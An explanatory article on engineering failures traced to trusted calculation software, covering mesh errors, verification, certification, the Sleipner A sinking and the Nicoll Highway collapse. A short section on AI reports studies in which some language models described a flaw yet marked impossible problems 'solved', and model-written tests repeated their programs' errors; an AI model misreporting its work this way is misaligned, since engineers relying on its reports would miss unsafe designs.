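# Engineering disasters from trusted calculation software, and the certification of AI-produced calculations

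## How a calculation becomes a certified design

Engineers calculate whether a bridge, a dam or a floor slab will be strong enough, usually before anyone builds it. Since the 1960s they have given computers more and more of this work. An engineer describes the structure to a program, the program calculates the forces inside it, and a licensed engineer signs documents based on those results, often without having worked any of them out by hand. This is mostly reliable, but a number of times wrong results have passed through respected software and formal checks into finished structures, and in medicine into radiotherapy doses that killed patients. AI systems have begun to produce such calculations too, but a human engineer still signs the documents.

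When engineers calculated by hand, the arithmetic took up most of the design time. Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) points out that this gave them time to reconsider their model. A program returns an answer in seconds, even if nobody has thought about the model.

### One wall, from water to drawing

Suppose an engineer is designing one long wall of a rectangular concrete water tank, four metres high and full to the top. The real wall has joints, pipes, slightly uneven concrete and corners where it meets its neighbours. The engineer replaces it with a simpler model, a vertical strip one metre wide, held rigidly at the base and free at the top. Engineers call this step idealisation, and it already involves a judgment about the supports. A rigidly held end is easy to describe mathematically, but no laboratory has ever had one, according to *What is Verification and Validation?*,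 a leaflet from NAFEMS, the international association for engineering simulation.

The next step is to calculate the loads. Water pressure increases by 9.81 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²) for each metre of depth, from zero at the surface to about 39 kN/m² at the base. The average pressure is half of that, and the total push on the strip is about 78 kN. All of this force has to pass into the base, so the shear force at the foot of the wall (the force that tends to slide one part of a structure across the part next to it) is also about 78 kN.

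The push also bends the wall. It acts, in effect, a third of the way up, at 1.33 m, so its turning effect about the base, called the bending moment, is 78 × 1.33, or about 105 kilonewton-metres (kNm). The bending stretches the concrete on the wet face and squeezes it on the dry face. Concrete is weak in tension, so the designer puts steel bars near the wet face. If γ is the weight of a cubic metre of water and h is the depth, the shear force is γh²/2 and the bending moment is γh³/6.

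The engineer then compares these forces with the wall's strength, following a code of practice, which is a published set of rules for loads, materials and methods. If the wall can resist a moment of 157 kNm, its strength is 1.5 times the demand, and that ratio is the factor of safety. Many codes split the margin between two factors, one that increases the loads and one that reduces the strength of the materials. The engineer checks shear separately, because a wall with plenty of steel to resist bending can still fail in shear, often suddenly.

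Someone then has to show the steel on a drawing. Engineer-it's online guide *Control strategies for structural design* recommends that designers check this step separately, and take special care where software passes results automatically from one program to another. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *20 safety lessons from 20 years of CROSS-UK* (2026) describes a case in which several columns of an eight-storey building were missing from drawings generated from a digital model, and nobody noticed before construction.

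### Finite element analysis

The strip formula stops working near the corners of the tank, around a pipe opening, or in a curved wall. In these places engineers use finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces, called elements, and solves for the forces and deformations in all of them together. The complete set of elements is the mesh, and The Open University calls replacing the object with a mesh "discretisation". IEEE's *Finite Element Analysis* traces the method to engineers of the 1950s who needed a systematic way to analyse irregular aircraft structures.

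The program assumes a simple pattern of deformation inside each element. It then assembles one large set of equations, K U = F, and solves it for U, the unknown movements of the points where elements meet. F lists the loads, and K describes how stiff the elements are and how they connect. The program uses the differences between neighbouring movements to calculate how much each element has stretched or sheared, converts that into stress (force per unit area), and adds up the stress across a section to get a shear force or a bending moment. The forces that decide the design are therefore calculated last, and they can be inaccurate even when the movements look accurate.

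A coarse mesh can seriously understate the shear force at the base of the tank wall. Suppose a program divides the wall into equal elements, stacked vertically, and reports the shear force at the mid-height of each. With one element for the whole wall, the reported force is 20 kN, about a quarter of the true 78 kN at the base. With four elements, the lowest one gives 60 kN; with eight, 69 kN; and with sixteen, 74 kN. The program's arithmetic is correct in every run. The remedy is to repeat the analysis with smaller elements until the result stops changing.

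Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that the computer solved the equations correctly, from validation, which shows that the equations describe the real object well enough for the purpose. In a leaflet, NAFEMS divides verification into two parts. Code verification, mainly the software developer's job, tests whether the program does what its mathematics requires, for example by comparing its output with known exact solutions. Calculation verification estimates the error in one analysis, and is the user's job because the developer cannot know what mesh the user will choose. NAFEMS therefore attributes large errors from a coarse mesh to the user, and says that the lack of mesh-refinement studies is often the largest omission in solid mechanics verification.

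Validation ultimately needs physical tests. NAFEMS recommends hiding the test results from the modellers until they have finished, since people otherwise tune the model to match them. Few tanks or office floors get such a test, and for ordinary structures engineers rely on the code of practice instead. For these structures, *Time to reflect* (MacLeod, 2016) describes validation as asking whether the designer has addressed all the relevant issues and whether the rules are adequate for them.

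### How a wrong number gets in

The most obvious cause of a wrong calculation is a program bug, where the software does not do what its programmers intended. ICE reports that in 2016 a building control officer spotted a recurring error in submitted calculations, which turned out to come from a flaw in the design software. CROSS (2025), a report from the confidential British scheme Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures, raises a related worry about firms that keep using outdated versions of software.

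In a poor numerical approximation, by contrast, the program works as intended but the user's model is too coarse to give an accurate result. The tank wall modelled with one element is an example. A much larger one is Sleipner A, the North Sea platform whose concrete base sank in 1991 after a finite element analysis underestimated the shear in its walls.

A calculation can also model the object wrongly. If the engineer assumes that the roof slab holds the top of the tank wall in place, the calculated moment at the base falls from 105 kNm to 42 kNm. But if the builder never ties the roof to the wall, the wall lacks that support. A factor of safety of 1.5 gives the wall a strength of 63 kNm, and it reaches that limit when the water is about 3.4 m deep, before the tank is full. NAFEMS's *Assessing Errors in Analysis Models* makes the general point that safety factors allow for uncertain loads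 and materials and, strictly speaking, not for errors of analysis.

*What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a real case in which a house needed a concrete slab at first-floor level to carry masonry walls that did not line up with the walls below. To save time, the designer modelled the masonry as thin concrete walls. The software treated these as stiff beams that helped to hold the slab up, so it underestimated how much the slab would sag and how much steel it needed. The builder put in less than half the reinforcement required, and the slab cracked. Nobody had done even a basic hand check, which is a short calculation by a simple method, done without the software.

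Sometimes the engineer understands the object well enough, but the software cannot represent it. Engineer-it's *Modelling process* tells users to ask whether the software can implement their model. For instance, an element that represents a beam as a line cannot show the concentrated stress at a bolted bracket. A program written for thin plates will still return numbers for a wall almost as thick as it is tall.

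The input data can be wrong. Typing a depth of 3 m instead of 4 m cuts the moment from 105 kNm to 44 kNm, because the moment grows with the cube of the depth. The wrong value may also be in a library that the user never opens. For example, a reporter to CROSS (2026) found a steel section with erroneous properties in structural analysis software.

The last kind of error is omitting a condition the structure must withstand, which can leave every number in the calculation correct. When the tank is empty, wet soil outside may push the wall inward, which reverses the bending and requires steel on the other face. An engineer who analyses only the full tank can do so correctly and still design an unsafe wall. ICE's collection includes an offshore mast whose top section, according to the person who reported its failure, had been designed for wind but not for waves. Building Engineer's *Concern over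 construction sequence of concrete frame* calls it "not uncommon" for analysis models to miss key stages of construction, when a half-built frame carries its loads differently from the finished one.

Most of the best-known disasters involving calculation software were not caused by program bugs in the narrow sense. The main exception is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose control software contained programming faults. Lockhart (2026), in *Calculation models*, a guide for practising engineers, similarly argues that failures in structural work generally begin with unexamined assumptions and rarely with unknown equations. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a count. CROSS has published more than a thousand reports, but people submit them voluntarily, so they show what can happen but give little indication of how often.

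Sorting errors this way is useful because each kind of check catches only some kinds of error. Testing the program against exact solutions finds bugs. Refining the mesh improves the approximation but does not remove a roof support that exists only in the model. A hand check may expose these errors and the mistyped depth, but it will miss the empty tank unless the checker thinks to consider it.

### Licence, seal, standard of care, independent check

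A licence is a government's permission for a person to practise engineering. In the United States, each state issues its own licences based on education, experience and examinations. O'Beirne (2024), in *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, quotes the model law that the national council of licensing boards offers to the states. That law covers work that requires engineering education, training and experience and that may affect public health, safety and welfare. Britain has no general licence for structural engineers, but chartered membership of a professional institution serves much of the same purpose.

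The seal is the stamp or signature by which a licensed engineer certifies a document. *Section 6735* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023) requires a signature, a seal or stamp, and a date on all final civil engineering calculations and on plans released for construction. Interim documents must carry a label such as "not for construction". The engineer must have prepared the work or had responsible charge of it, which roughly means directing it and making its engineering decisions. O'Beirne explains that the design firm carries the contractual liability, but the individual who seals the work is also personally liable as a professional, potentially even to members of the public.

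The standard of care is the skill and diligence that the law expects of a reasonably competent engineer in the same position. Negligence depends on how carefully and skillfully the engineer worked, not on whether the result was correct. Buying well-regarded software does not shift the duty to the vendor. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1232 & 1170* concludes that responsibility for all outputs ultimately "rests with the designer, not the software supplier".

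An independent check is a review by people separate from the designers, and its scope varies widely. IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* offers four levels. The checker may confirm only that the designers have carried out all the required analyses, examine selected critical elements, make a basic review for failures that could bring the structure down, or go through every element in detail. A client told only that a design "has been checked" therefore knows little about how thorough the check was. In the strictest form of independent check, the checkers build their own model without starting from the designers' numbers.

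### Three ways of using AI

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write prose, code and calculations. The simplest way to use one is to give it the problem and ask for the answer. For the tank, it would write out the pressure, the shear force and the moment much as above. IStructE's *Calculation models*, a companion guide on language models, advises engineers against this, citing an answer GPT-4 gave in June 2025 about its own reliability. Newer models have made that evidence out of date for routine problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that four models solved all 52 of its standard mechanics problems.

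They also set 30 problems in which one changed value made the stated situation impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Several models rejected all 30. Three other recent models failed to reject 12 of their combined 90, and in 11 of those replies the model described the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". A program that collected only the status would miss a flaw that an engineer would learn of by reading the whole reply.

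In the second use, the language model writes the input and a conventional solver does the computing. A year ago, there was a strong case for dividing the work this way. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, found that six models of late 2025 made errors 68 to 82% smaller on average when they set up an equation for a solver than when they gave the number directly. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, built a system that turns a written description of a frame into input files for three widely used analysis programs. For each of the 20 frames tested, 90 to 100% of runs were correct. But the descriptions already stated the supports, loads and materials, so people had made the choice that went wrong in the cracked slab.

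A language model can also write the finite element program itself. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested this on 17 tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. One leading model, allowed to run and revise its code, had a 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance that all three were correct. The models also tested their own programs, and in 28.5% of 249 failed runs the tests contained the same error as the program. Such a common-cause error defeats both a calculation and its check because they share a source. For the same reason, IStructE says that the checker should not use the same language model as the designer for the stricter categories of check on British road structures.

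The third use is the surrogate model, a neural network or other fitted function that engineers train on simulation results and then use in place of the simulation. It involves no language model. A surrogate can return the stresses in a new design almost at once, so a designer can compare thousands of shapes. If its training solutions came from a coarse mesh, it also learns the errors of that mesh. Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, trained such networks on plates with holes and solids with cavities, and none of them generalized to a substantially finer mesh. Of the networks for three-dimensional solids, the one that best predicted movements was among the worst at predicting stress, which the strength comparison uses.

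An average error can also hide large errors in the designs that matter most. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, Wade and Teferra (2026) found worst-case errors about ten times the mean in a heat-conduction problem, and traced them to inputs beyond the range of the training data. A tank six metres deep would be such an input for a surrogate trained on tanks up to four metres deep, and the network would return a bending moment for it as quickly as for a tank within that range.

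## Sleipner A: a finite element error that sank a platform

Relying on a coarse mesh was dangerous long before surrogate models existed. On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a gas platform for the North Sea, sank during a test in a fjord at Stavanger, Norway. One of its walls was much weaker than the designers believed, partly because a coarse finite element analysis had given them about half the true shear force.

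### The sinking

Sleipner A was a Condeep, a platform that stands on the sea floor on a hollow concrete base. Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company, had ordered it from Norwegian Contractors, which had already built eleven Condeeps. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes a base 110 m high with 24 cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. The outer walls were curved and the walls between the cells were straight. Where the straight walls met, they enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The base had 32 tricells, all open at the top, so the sea filled them as soon as the tops of the cells went under. A wall between a flooded tricell and a shaft then had the full water pressure on one side and far less on the other.

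To fit the deck, the builders pump water into the cells as ballast until the base floats almost submerged. They float the deck over it and pump the water out, and the rising base lifts the deck. During this operation the base sits about 20 m deeper than it will in service, so the water pressure on it is the highest it should ever experience. Designers of Condeeps could not simply thicken the walls, because a base that is too heavy will not float or will be unstable under tow. They therefore worked with rather low factors of safety.

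The base was about 5 m short of the planned depth when, at 05.49, the people on board heard a loud bang and then two smaller ones. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into the drilling shaft, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The pumps could not keep up, and the base sank in about 18 minutes, imploding on the way down. The wall had failed under the pressure of about 65 m of water.

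All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, and NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) also records no injuries. Some web pages, including Bad.Technology's *Sleipner A*, wrongly report that a worker died.

Collins and colleagues put the cost of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991), published ten days after the sinking, gave $194 million for the structure.

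### Shear forces at 53% of the correct value

Statoil's investigators considered 24 other possible causes before settling on the tricell walls and the joints next to them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that the designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements and calculated the forces for all the relevant loads in one global analysis. In the area that failed, the calculated shear forces were only 53% of the correct values. Other accounts put the shortfall at 43 or 45% instead of 47%.

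With 23,000 elements for a structure of this size, the model had only a handful for any one wall. In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) used internal company reports and interviews with the engineers to trace how the mesh in the tricell walls became even coarser. During the design, the team found that these walls were too long for their thickness. Thickening them would have added weight, so the team filled in the sharp corners of the tricells with concrete, which shortened the walls. In the model, the team added a triangular element at each corner, which reduced the number of elements along the wall from six to four. They thought the change would not affect accuracy.

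A short calculation suggests how much shear force a coarse mesh could miss. In an evenly loaded wall, the shear force is zero in the middle and grows steadily towards the ends. If the program reports the shear at the centre of each element, as in the tank example, the outermost of six equal rectangular elements gives 83% of the force at the end of the wall, and the outermost of four gives 75%. The four-element mesh therefore misses a quarter of the force even though its elements are well-shaped, compared with nearly half in Sleipner's analysis.

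The shape of the elements probably explains much of the difference. Those in the tricells had slanted sides, 13 and 26 degrees out of square. Veritec, which Statoil had hired to review the design, expressed concern that irregular elements, mainly long and narrow ones, might make the results inaccurate. Two consultants then checked the model for Norwegian Contractors and proposed corrections in several places, but the team judged the slant in the tricells harmless and left it. The team had some grounds for this, since according to a handbook for the software, results were generally good for slants up to 45 degrees, and one of the consultants had found similar elements in the approved design of an earlier platform.

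### The strength formula and the steel

Designers needed the shear force to decide where to put stirrups, which are steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and tie its two faces together. They calculated how much shear the concrete could resist without stirrups using a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which drew on a 1971 American code. Compression along a wall helps it resist shear, and the formula seriously overstated this benefit. According to Collins and colleagues, it predicted that the tricell wall would fail at a head of 120 m, almost twice the 65 m at which it actually failed.

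The wall had closely spaced stirrups in its bottom third and fewer near mid-height, and they stopped just below the point of failure. The designers had also placed T-headed bars across each corner, about a metre long, with a steel plate welded to each end as an anchor. The first drawings had instead shown a bar bent like a bicycle handlebar. Norwegian Contractors had adopted the bent bar after the tricell corners of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, cracked during construction in the 1970s. But Wackers found that the firm had T-headed bars left over from another project and that it asked to use them. The engineering company that designed the reinforcement, Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, checked the substitution and agreed.

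After the sinking, the same company hired Collins and Vecchio, of the University of Toronto, to work out why the wall had failed. They also used finite element analysis, but with a model of reinforced concrete that their group had developed from laboratory tests. Their first run predicted that the wall would fail at 62 m of head, by shear around the ends of the T-headed bars. They already knew the wall had failed, so this was not the blind test that NAFEMS recommends for validation. But Norwegian Contractors also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause.

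The Toronto group also varied the steel in 14 analyses. Without stirrups, the T-headed bars added little strength until they were about 1.3 m long, enough to reach three-quarters of the way into the cell wall. With stirrups, about 0.8 m was enough. Either continuing the stirrups further up or lengthening the bars by about half a metre would have let the tricell resist roughly 20 m more head. The wall had to withstand 70 m, so the base would have survived the test with either change, but with a factor of safety of only about 1.2. Collins and colleagues use 1.5 as the standard, which means no failure before 105 m.

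### Why the software never flagged the wall

The design software checked several thousand locations on the structure for several hundred load cases, too many to check by hand. The engineers relied on it to pick out the critical locations, where the calculated force came close to the calculated strength, and then checked those manually. At 65 m of head, the real wall had no margin left. But the calculated force was 53% of its true value and the calculated strength was about 1.85 times its true value, so the wall appeared to have roughly three and a half times the strength it needed, and the software never listed it for a manual check.

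Either error alone would probably have hidden the wall's weakness. With the correct force, the code's formula predicts failure at 120 m, beyond the 105 m yardstick. (This assumes that the Toronto group calculated the 120 m from correct forces, which their comparison with the real failure implies.) With the wrong force and the wall's real strength, failure appears to come at 65 divided by 0.53, or about 123 m, which is also beyond the yardstick.

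The drawings were not much help to a human reader either. To save money, the engineering company had agreed to produce fewer of them. One drawing of a tricell showed every kind of bar used at any height, and a separate list gave the number of bars per metre at each level, with a zero where there were none. Two of the company's engineers told Wackers that someone had proposed putting a minimum amount of steel at every level, regardless of what the software calculated. The proposal was rejected because it would have added cost and weight, the thinned walls had little room, and the engineers trusted the calculated results.

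Besides blaming the analysis, Statoil's investigators concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint at the corner of the tricell needed its own detailed analysis. The designers had given it the same shear steel as the walls beside it. The 120 m figure supports Statoil's conclusion, since an engineer who had the right shear force and followed the code would still have accepted the wall without stirrups at that height. It is possible that a force twice as large would have made the designers look harder at the corner, and that stirrups alone would have saved the base that day, but this assumes the designers would have been more cautious than their code required.

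The finite element error was therefore only half of the cause, though short accounts usually present it as the whole. A finer mesh with better-shaped elements would have corrected the force but not the strength formula. The formula was a failure of validation, because the engineers could apply it perfectly and still get a strength that real concrete walls do not have. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997), a paper from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, also names two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and the unfortunate arrangement of the steel.

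### The hand check

The shear force in the wall takes only a few lines to calculate. Consider a horizontal strip of wall one metre high that spans a length L between two corners, with the water pushing evenly on it at pressure p. The total push is pL. Because the strip and its load are symmetrical, each end carries half:

shear force = pL/2

For a wall 5 m long this is 2.5p. No assumption about the stiffness of the concrete or the corners enters into it, because the two ends have to carry the whole load between them in any case. The bending moment does depend on the corners. If they hold the ends of the wall rigidly, then

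end moment = pL²/12

which for 5 m is 25p/12, or 2.083p. These match the values NAFEMS gives for a pressure of one unit, 2.5 and 2.083. Real corners turn slightly under load, which reduces the moment at the end, so the hand figure errs on the safe side.

The wall failed under 65 m of head. Seawater weighs about 10.05 kN per cubic metre, so the pressure was about 653 kN/m². The shear force at each end of the strip was then about 1,630 kN, and the end moment at most about 1,360 kNm. The computer output gave 53% of that shear force, about 865 kN, so it left out nearly half of the water's load on the wall. An engineer who expected 1,630 kN and found 865 kN could not have blamed the difference on rounding, or on the stiffness of the corners, which does not affect the shear.

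NAFEMS considers the hand-calculated values adequate for designing the tricell, but the Sleipner engineers do not appear to have calculated them. However, this check tests only the force, not the strength, so the engineer would still have had to doubt the code or at least treat the corner as a special case.

### One mesh, several answers

NAFEMS set the tricell as a challenge for analysts 25 years after the accident. The model covered one-sixth of a tricell, which is enough because of symmetry, and used simple four-cornered elements that the analyst made progressively smaller. Since the correct shear force was known to be 2.5 for a unit pressure, NAFEMS could measure the error of each mesh. The error depended at least as much on how the analyst extracted the force from the results as on the mesh.

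One way to calculate the shear force is to add up the nodal forces, which are the forces that neighbouring elements exert on each other at the points where they meet. The program finds the movements by making these forces balance the loads, so their total is right on any mesh. With this method the shear force was exactly 2.5 even on the coarsest mesh. The bending moment and the compression along the wall changed by more than 10% as the mesh became finer, because they depend on relative stiffness. The moment settled at about 0.875 of the hand-calculated value.

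Another common method, stress linearisation, adds up the stresses inside the elements across a chosen section. Those stresses need not balance the load exactly. NAFEMS first tried the method at the middle of a simplified model of the wall. With two elements along each edge, it gave a bending moment of 0.087 instead of the true 0.260. The error fell below 5% only with 32 elements along each edge, and even on that mesh, using only the stresses from one side of the section would have given a 20% error.

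The method did worse on the tricell itself. Coarse meshes gave a shear force with the wrong sign on one side of the section. Even on the finest mesh, the answers varied by 0.47, about a fifth of the true force, depending on exactly where the analyst took the stresses. The section ends at a sharp corner, where the theoretical stress is infinite, and this distorts the computed stresses nearby however small the elements are. Refining the mesh until the result stops changing is sound advice, but the analyst needs to track a quantity that settles, since the stresses at such a corner may never do so.

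The analyst can also read the stress at the Gauss point, the one point inside each element where the program calculates it. In a rectangular element under this loading, that stress gives the exact average shear for the section through the point. But the shear force is greatest at the end of the wall, and in the coarsest mesh the Gauss point is only a quarter of the way along, where the force is 1.25. An analyst who takes this as the maximum gets half the true value. Knowing that the force grows steadily from zero at mid-span, the analyst can double it to get exactly 2.5. NAFEMS also put a thin element beside the end of the wall, which brought the result within 0.5% of the true value.

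All of this works only if the elements are rectangular. When NAFEMS repeated the exercise with distorted elements similar to those in the Sleipner model, the shear force was wrong by about 48% even for the section through the Gauss point, and by about 62% when used as the maximum for the wall. The test shows that this kind of distortion can produce an error as large as Sleipner's, although it does not reproduce the original analysis, which used three-dimensional blocks. It also suggests that engineers could have obtained a far more accurate shear force from the original computer run by using the nodal forces, which balance the load even in a coarse, distorted mesh.

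NAFEMS attributes the coarse mesh to the computers of the time, which could not handle a finer model of the complete structure. In that situation, engineers normally build a separate, finer model of the important regions. Ivar's paper called for more robust ways of calculating forces from the results, and for commercial software to warn users automatically of a risk of error.

### The reviews and the replacement

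Collins and colleagues note that the project's expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures did not detect the design errors. Statoil said that the internal controls of Norwegian Contractors and a subcontractor should have caught them, and that the engineers had relied on the global analysis with few independent evaluations of its results. But Wackers found that Statoil itself had wanted to spend fewer of its own staff's hours on quality assurance than on earlier platforms, and that it hired Veritec to review only documents that Statoil selected.

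Wackers argues that there was no error the designers could have recognised at the time. He accepts the technical findings, but points out that no rule banned slanted elements, that the angles were within the handbook's limit, and that every change passed its reviews. In his view, investigators saw errors because they already knew the outcome. But a professor of marine engineering told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong.

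Wackers makes a good case about the mesh but is less convincing about the shear force, because an engineer can work out that each end of a wall carries half the load without knowing of an accident. Hindsight does make it easier to choose this wall out of several thousand locations. But by his own account, the tricell corners of Statfjord A had cracked in the 1970s, and Norwegian Contractors knew they were a weak point.

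The firm had made the same error in another base, for Shell's Draugen platform, which was under construction at the time. Comparing the two designs would therefore not have revealed the error. Shell paused work on the base and had its own staff and outsiders analyse the structure independently. After about three months, their results agreed with those from Norwegian Contractors' tests, and construction resumed. Shell's manager for the Draugen base, Sigbjørn Egeland, told the museum that from then on independent experts had to test all the important conclusions.

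Statoil had promised gas to European buyers from 1 October 1993, and the lost production was worth perhaps a million dollars a day. Finding and correcting the flaws in the design software would have taken too long. Collins and colleagues report that the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods from the first Condeeps, twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, they had designed the whole replacement by hand and the builders had finished most of it. In Wackers's account, however, the new base largely followed the original design, with thicker walls and better corners, and the engineers checked a global analysis by manual calculation.

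The new base received its deck in April 1993, and gas production began that August. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* reports that insurers paid the owners of the gas field 2.3 billion kroner for the loss. The insurers and the uninsured owners then sought compensation from Norwegian Contractors and its parent company, Aker, which settled in 1996 for 340 million kroner without admitting liability.

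## Sound programs used on problems they could not represent

A finer mesh would have corrected the shear forces at Sleipner because the program's equations suited the wall, but it does not help when the equations leave out part of how the real object behaves. A program can check that the user has entered every value it needs, but it usually cannot check whether its equations apply to the soil or roof being analyzed, so a wrong answer looks just like a right one. An error of this kind contributed to the collapse of a deep excavation in Singapore in 2004, which killed four people. Similar errors preceded the fall of an arena roof in Connecticut in 1978 and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

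### The trench beside Nicoll Highway

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) had hired a joint venture of two builders, Nishimatsu and Lum Chang, to design and build part of an underground railway beside Nicoll Highway, a six-lane road. The builders were digging a trench 20 m wide and 33 m deep, where they would build the tunnel and then cover it. Most of the ground was soft marine clay under land reclaimed from the sea. *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) notes that earlier railway excavations in Singapore's reclaimed land had gone down only 18 to 20 m.

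Before digging began, workers cast two concrete walls in the ground to hold back the clay. As the trench got deeper, they fixed steel struts between the walls. Most struts pressed against a waler, a horizontal steel beam that spreads the force along the wall. The design had ten levels of struts, plus two layers of cement-hardened soil near the bottom. The walls were 0.8 m thick. A trench this deep in such poor ground would typically need walls about 1.5 m thick, according to *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse* (Ng, 2021).

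By the afternoon of 20 April 2004, the trench was about 31 m deep and nine levels of struts were in place. At about 3.30 pm the walls came together over a length of 80 to 100 m, and part of the highway sank by up to 13 m. Drivers stopped in time, but four people working on the site died.

### Method A

Soil consists of grains with water in the gaps between them. When something presses on the soil, the grains carry part of the pressure, called the effective stress, and the water carries the rest. The effective stress gives soil most of its strength, because grains that press harder on each other are harder to slide apart. The friction angle, φ′, describes how much strength the soil gains as this stress increases.

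Water drains from clay so slowly that very little escapes while a trench is open. The designers therefore correctly assumed that the clay would be undrained. When soft clay shears, its grains tend to pack closer together, but the trapped water prevents this. The water pressure rises instead, so the grains press on each other less and the clay becomes weaker.

The designers used PLAXIS, a finite element program for soil, which offered two ways of modelling undrained clay. In Method B, the user enters the undrained strength directly, normally from tests. In Method A, the user enters the friction angle and the program calculates the undrained strength. The designers chose Method A with the simple Mohr-Coulomb soil model, in which clay has no tendency to pack closer when sheared. The average effective stress in the model therefore stays constant until the clay fails, so the calculation leaves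 out the loss of strength that occurs in real soft clay.

The size of the error takes only a short calculation. Before anyone digs, the grains carry a vertical stress σ′ᵥ and a horizontal stress K₀σ′ᵥ, so the average is ½(1 + K₀)σ′ᵥ. For a clay whose strength comes entirely from friction, the greatest shear stress it can carry is this average multiplied by sin φ′:

undrained strength / σ′ᵥ = ½(1 + K₀) sin φ′

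A friction angle of 24° is plausible for this kind of clay. Its sine is 0.407, and by a common rule K₀ is 1 − sin φ′, or 0.593. The ratio of strength to σ′ᵥ is then 0.32, while tests on such clay usually give a ratio closer to 0.2. At a depth where σ′ᵥ is 200 kN/m², Method A would give a strength of 65 kN/m² and the tests about 40 kN/m². Ng puts the actual strength of the clay at the site at 20 to 40 kN/m².

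Experts disagree about how large the overestimate was. Richard Davies, a consultant whom the LTA appointed to investigate the collapse, put it at about 50%, according to a Tunnels & Tunnelling report on a 2006 meeting of engineers. That would make the true ratio about 0.22. Endicott gives 18%, which would make it 0.27. His figure is for clay that has finished settling under the weight above it, but the clay at this site was still settling, which may explain some of the difference.

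They agree much more closely on the consequences. Davies said Method A had underestimated the bending moments in the walls by a factor of two, and Ng and Endicott both report that the computed moments and movements were about half what they should have been. Endicott calculates that the computed force on the wall was only about 4% too low at any one stage of digging, but that the effect built up over the stages.

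Part of the reason is probably that the clay pushes on both sides of the wall. On the outside, the pressure at a given depth is roughly the weight of the soil above minus twice the clay's strength. At 30 m, that is 540 − 80 = 460 kN/m² if the strength is 40, and 420 if the program uses 60, only 9% less. But just below the floor of the trench, almost no soil is left on top, so the clay can push back with only about twice its strength. The same error raises this resistance from 80 to 120, so the foot of the wall appears to have 50% more support than it really has.

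PLAXIS solved its equations correctly, and Endicott reports that its manual recommended Method A. The method is not wrong for every soil, and effective stress itself is not the problem. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* (2010) also used effective stress, but with a more advanced model of the clay, based on laboratory tests that were not available until after the inquiry. Its results came reasonably close to the measured wall movements and strut forces.

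The designers had prepared the tender design with another program and at first used PLAXIS only to check it. PLAXIS then replaced that program, so they lost the check that a second program had provided. About three months before the collapse, a university professor who was looking at two other parts of the project noticed the error and pointed out that the designers should have used Method B. The designers replied that measurements of nearby walls, taken early in the digging, supported Method A. The LTA's senior technical staff agreed with the professor that the problem was serious, but Endicott writes that senior managers took no action.

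### What a hand check could have shown

Ng offers a rough estimate of the bending moment. Treat the wall between two supports as a simple beam 4.5 m long, and assume that the clay is so soft that it pushes sideways with its full weight, like a heavy liquid. At 33 m, with 18 kN/m³ for the soil and another 20 kN/m² for loads on the surface, the pressure is about 620 kN/m². The moment for each metre of wall is then

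wL²/8 = 620 × 4.5²/8 ≈ 1,600 kNm

If this estimate is close to the truth and the program's moments were half the true ones, an engineer would have calculated 1,600 by hand and got about 800 from the program. The difference should have prompted questions, but it would not have shown which figure was right. At Sleipner, the shear force could be calculated from the balance of forces alone. Here, the moment also depends on the relative stiffness of the wall, struts and soil, and Ng warns that the estimate gives only the order of magnitude. A designer who trusted the program could have blamed the difference on the rough estimate.

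A check on the clay's strength would have been harder to dismiss. The engineer could have looked up the undrained strength the program was using at, say, 30 m, or calculated it from the formula above, and compared it with the strengths from the site tests. This check needs no assumption about the struts, and it directly tests the quantity that Method A gets wrong.

### The connections

The second design error was in the connections between struts and walers, which Davies found had only half the strength that the British steel code required. The designers had overestimated the length of waler over which a strut's force would spread. They had also counted on splays, diagonal pieces that divide a strut's force between two points on the waler, but the trench's curve made these hard to fit and the builders left some out. Each omission raised the force on the connection by about 30%.

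In February 2004, some of the steel plates stiffening the walers in a nearby part of the trench buckled. The contractor replaced them with steel channels, which looked sturdier. Later tests showed that the channels were about as strong as the plates but failed suddenly, while the plates gave way gradually. The official inquiry commented that with plates throughout, the failure would probably have been slower and confined to a smaller area.

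### Warnings on the site

The walls moved much further than the program had predicted. At the 2006 meeting, a member of the inquiry said that readings from about 70% of the 31 inclinometers, which measure sideways movement, had exceeded the predicted values. The movements may have seemed less alarming because they were so widespread. In a letter to World Construction Network, Davies stressed that large movements had also occurred outside the collapsed section, and that this had affected the attitude of the people involved.

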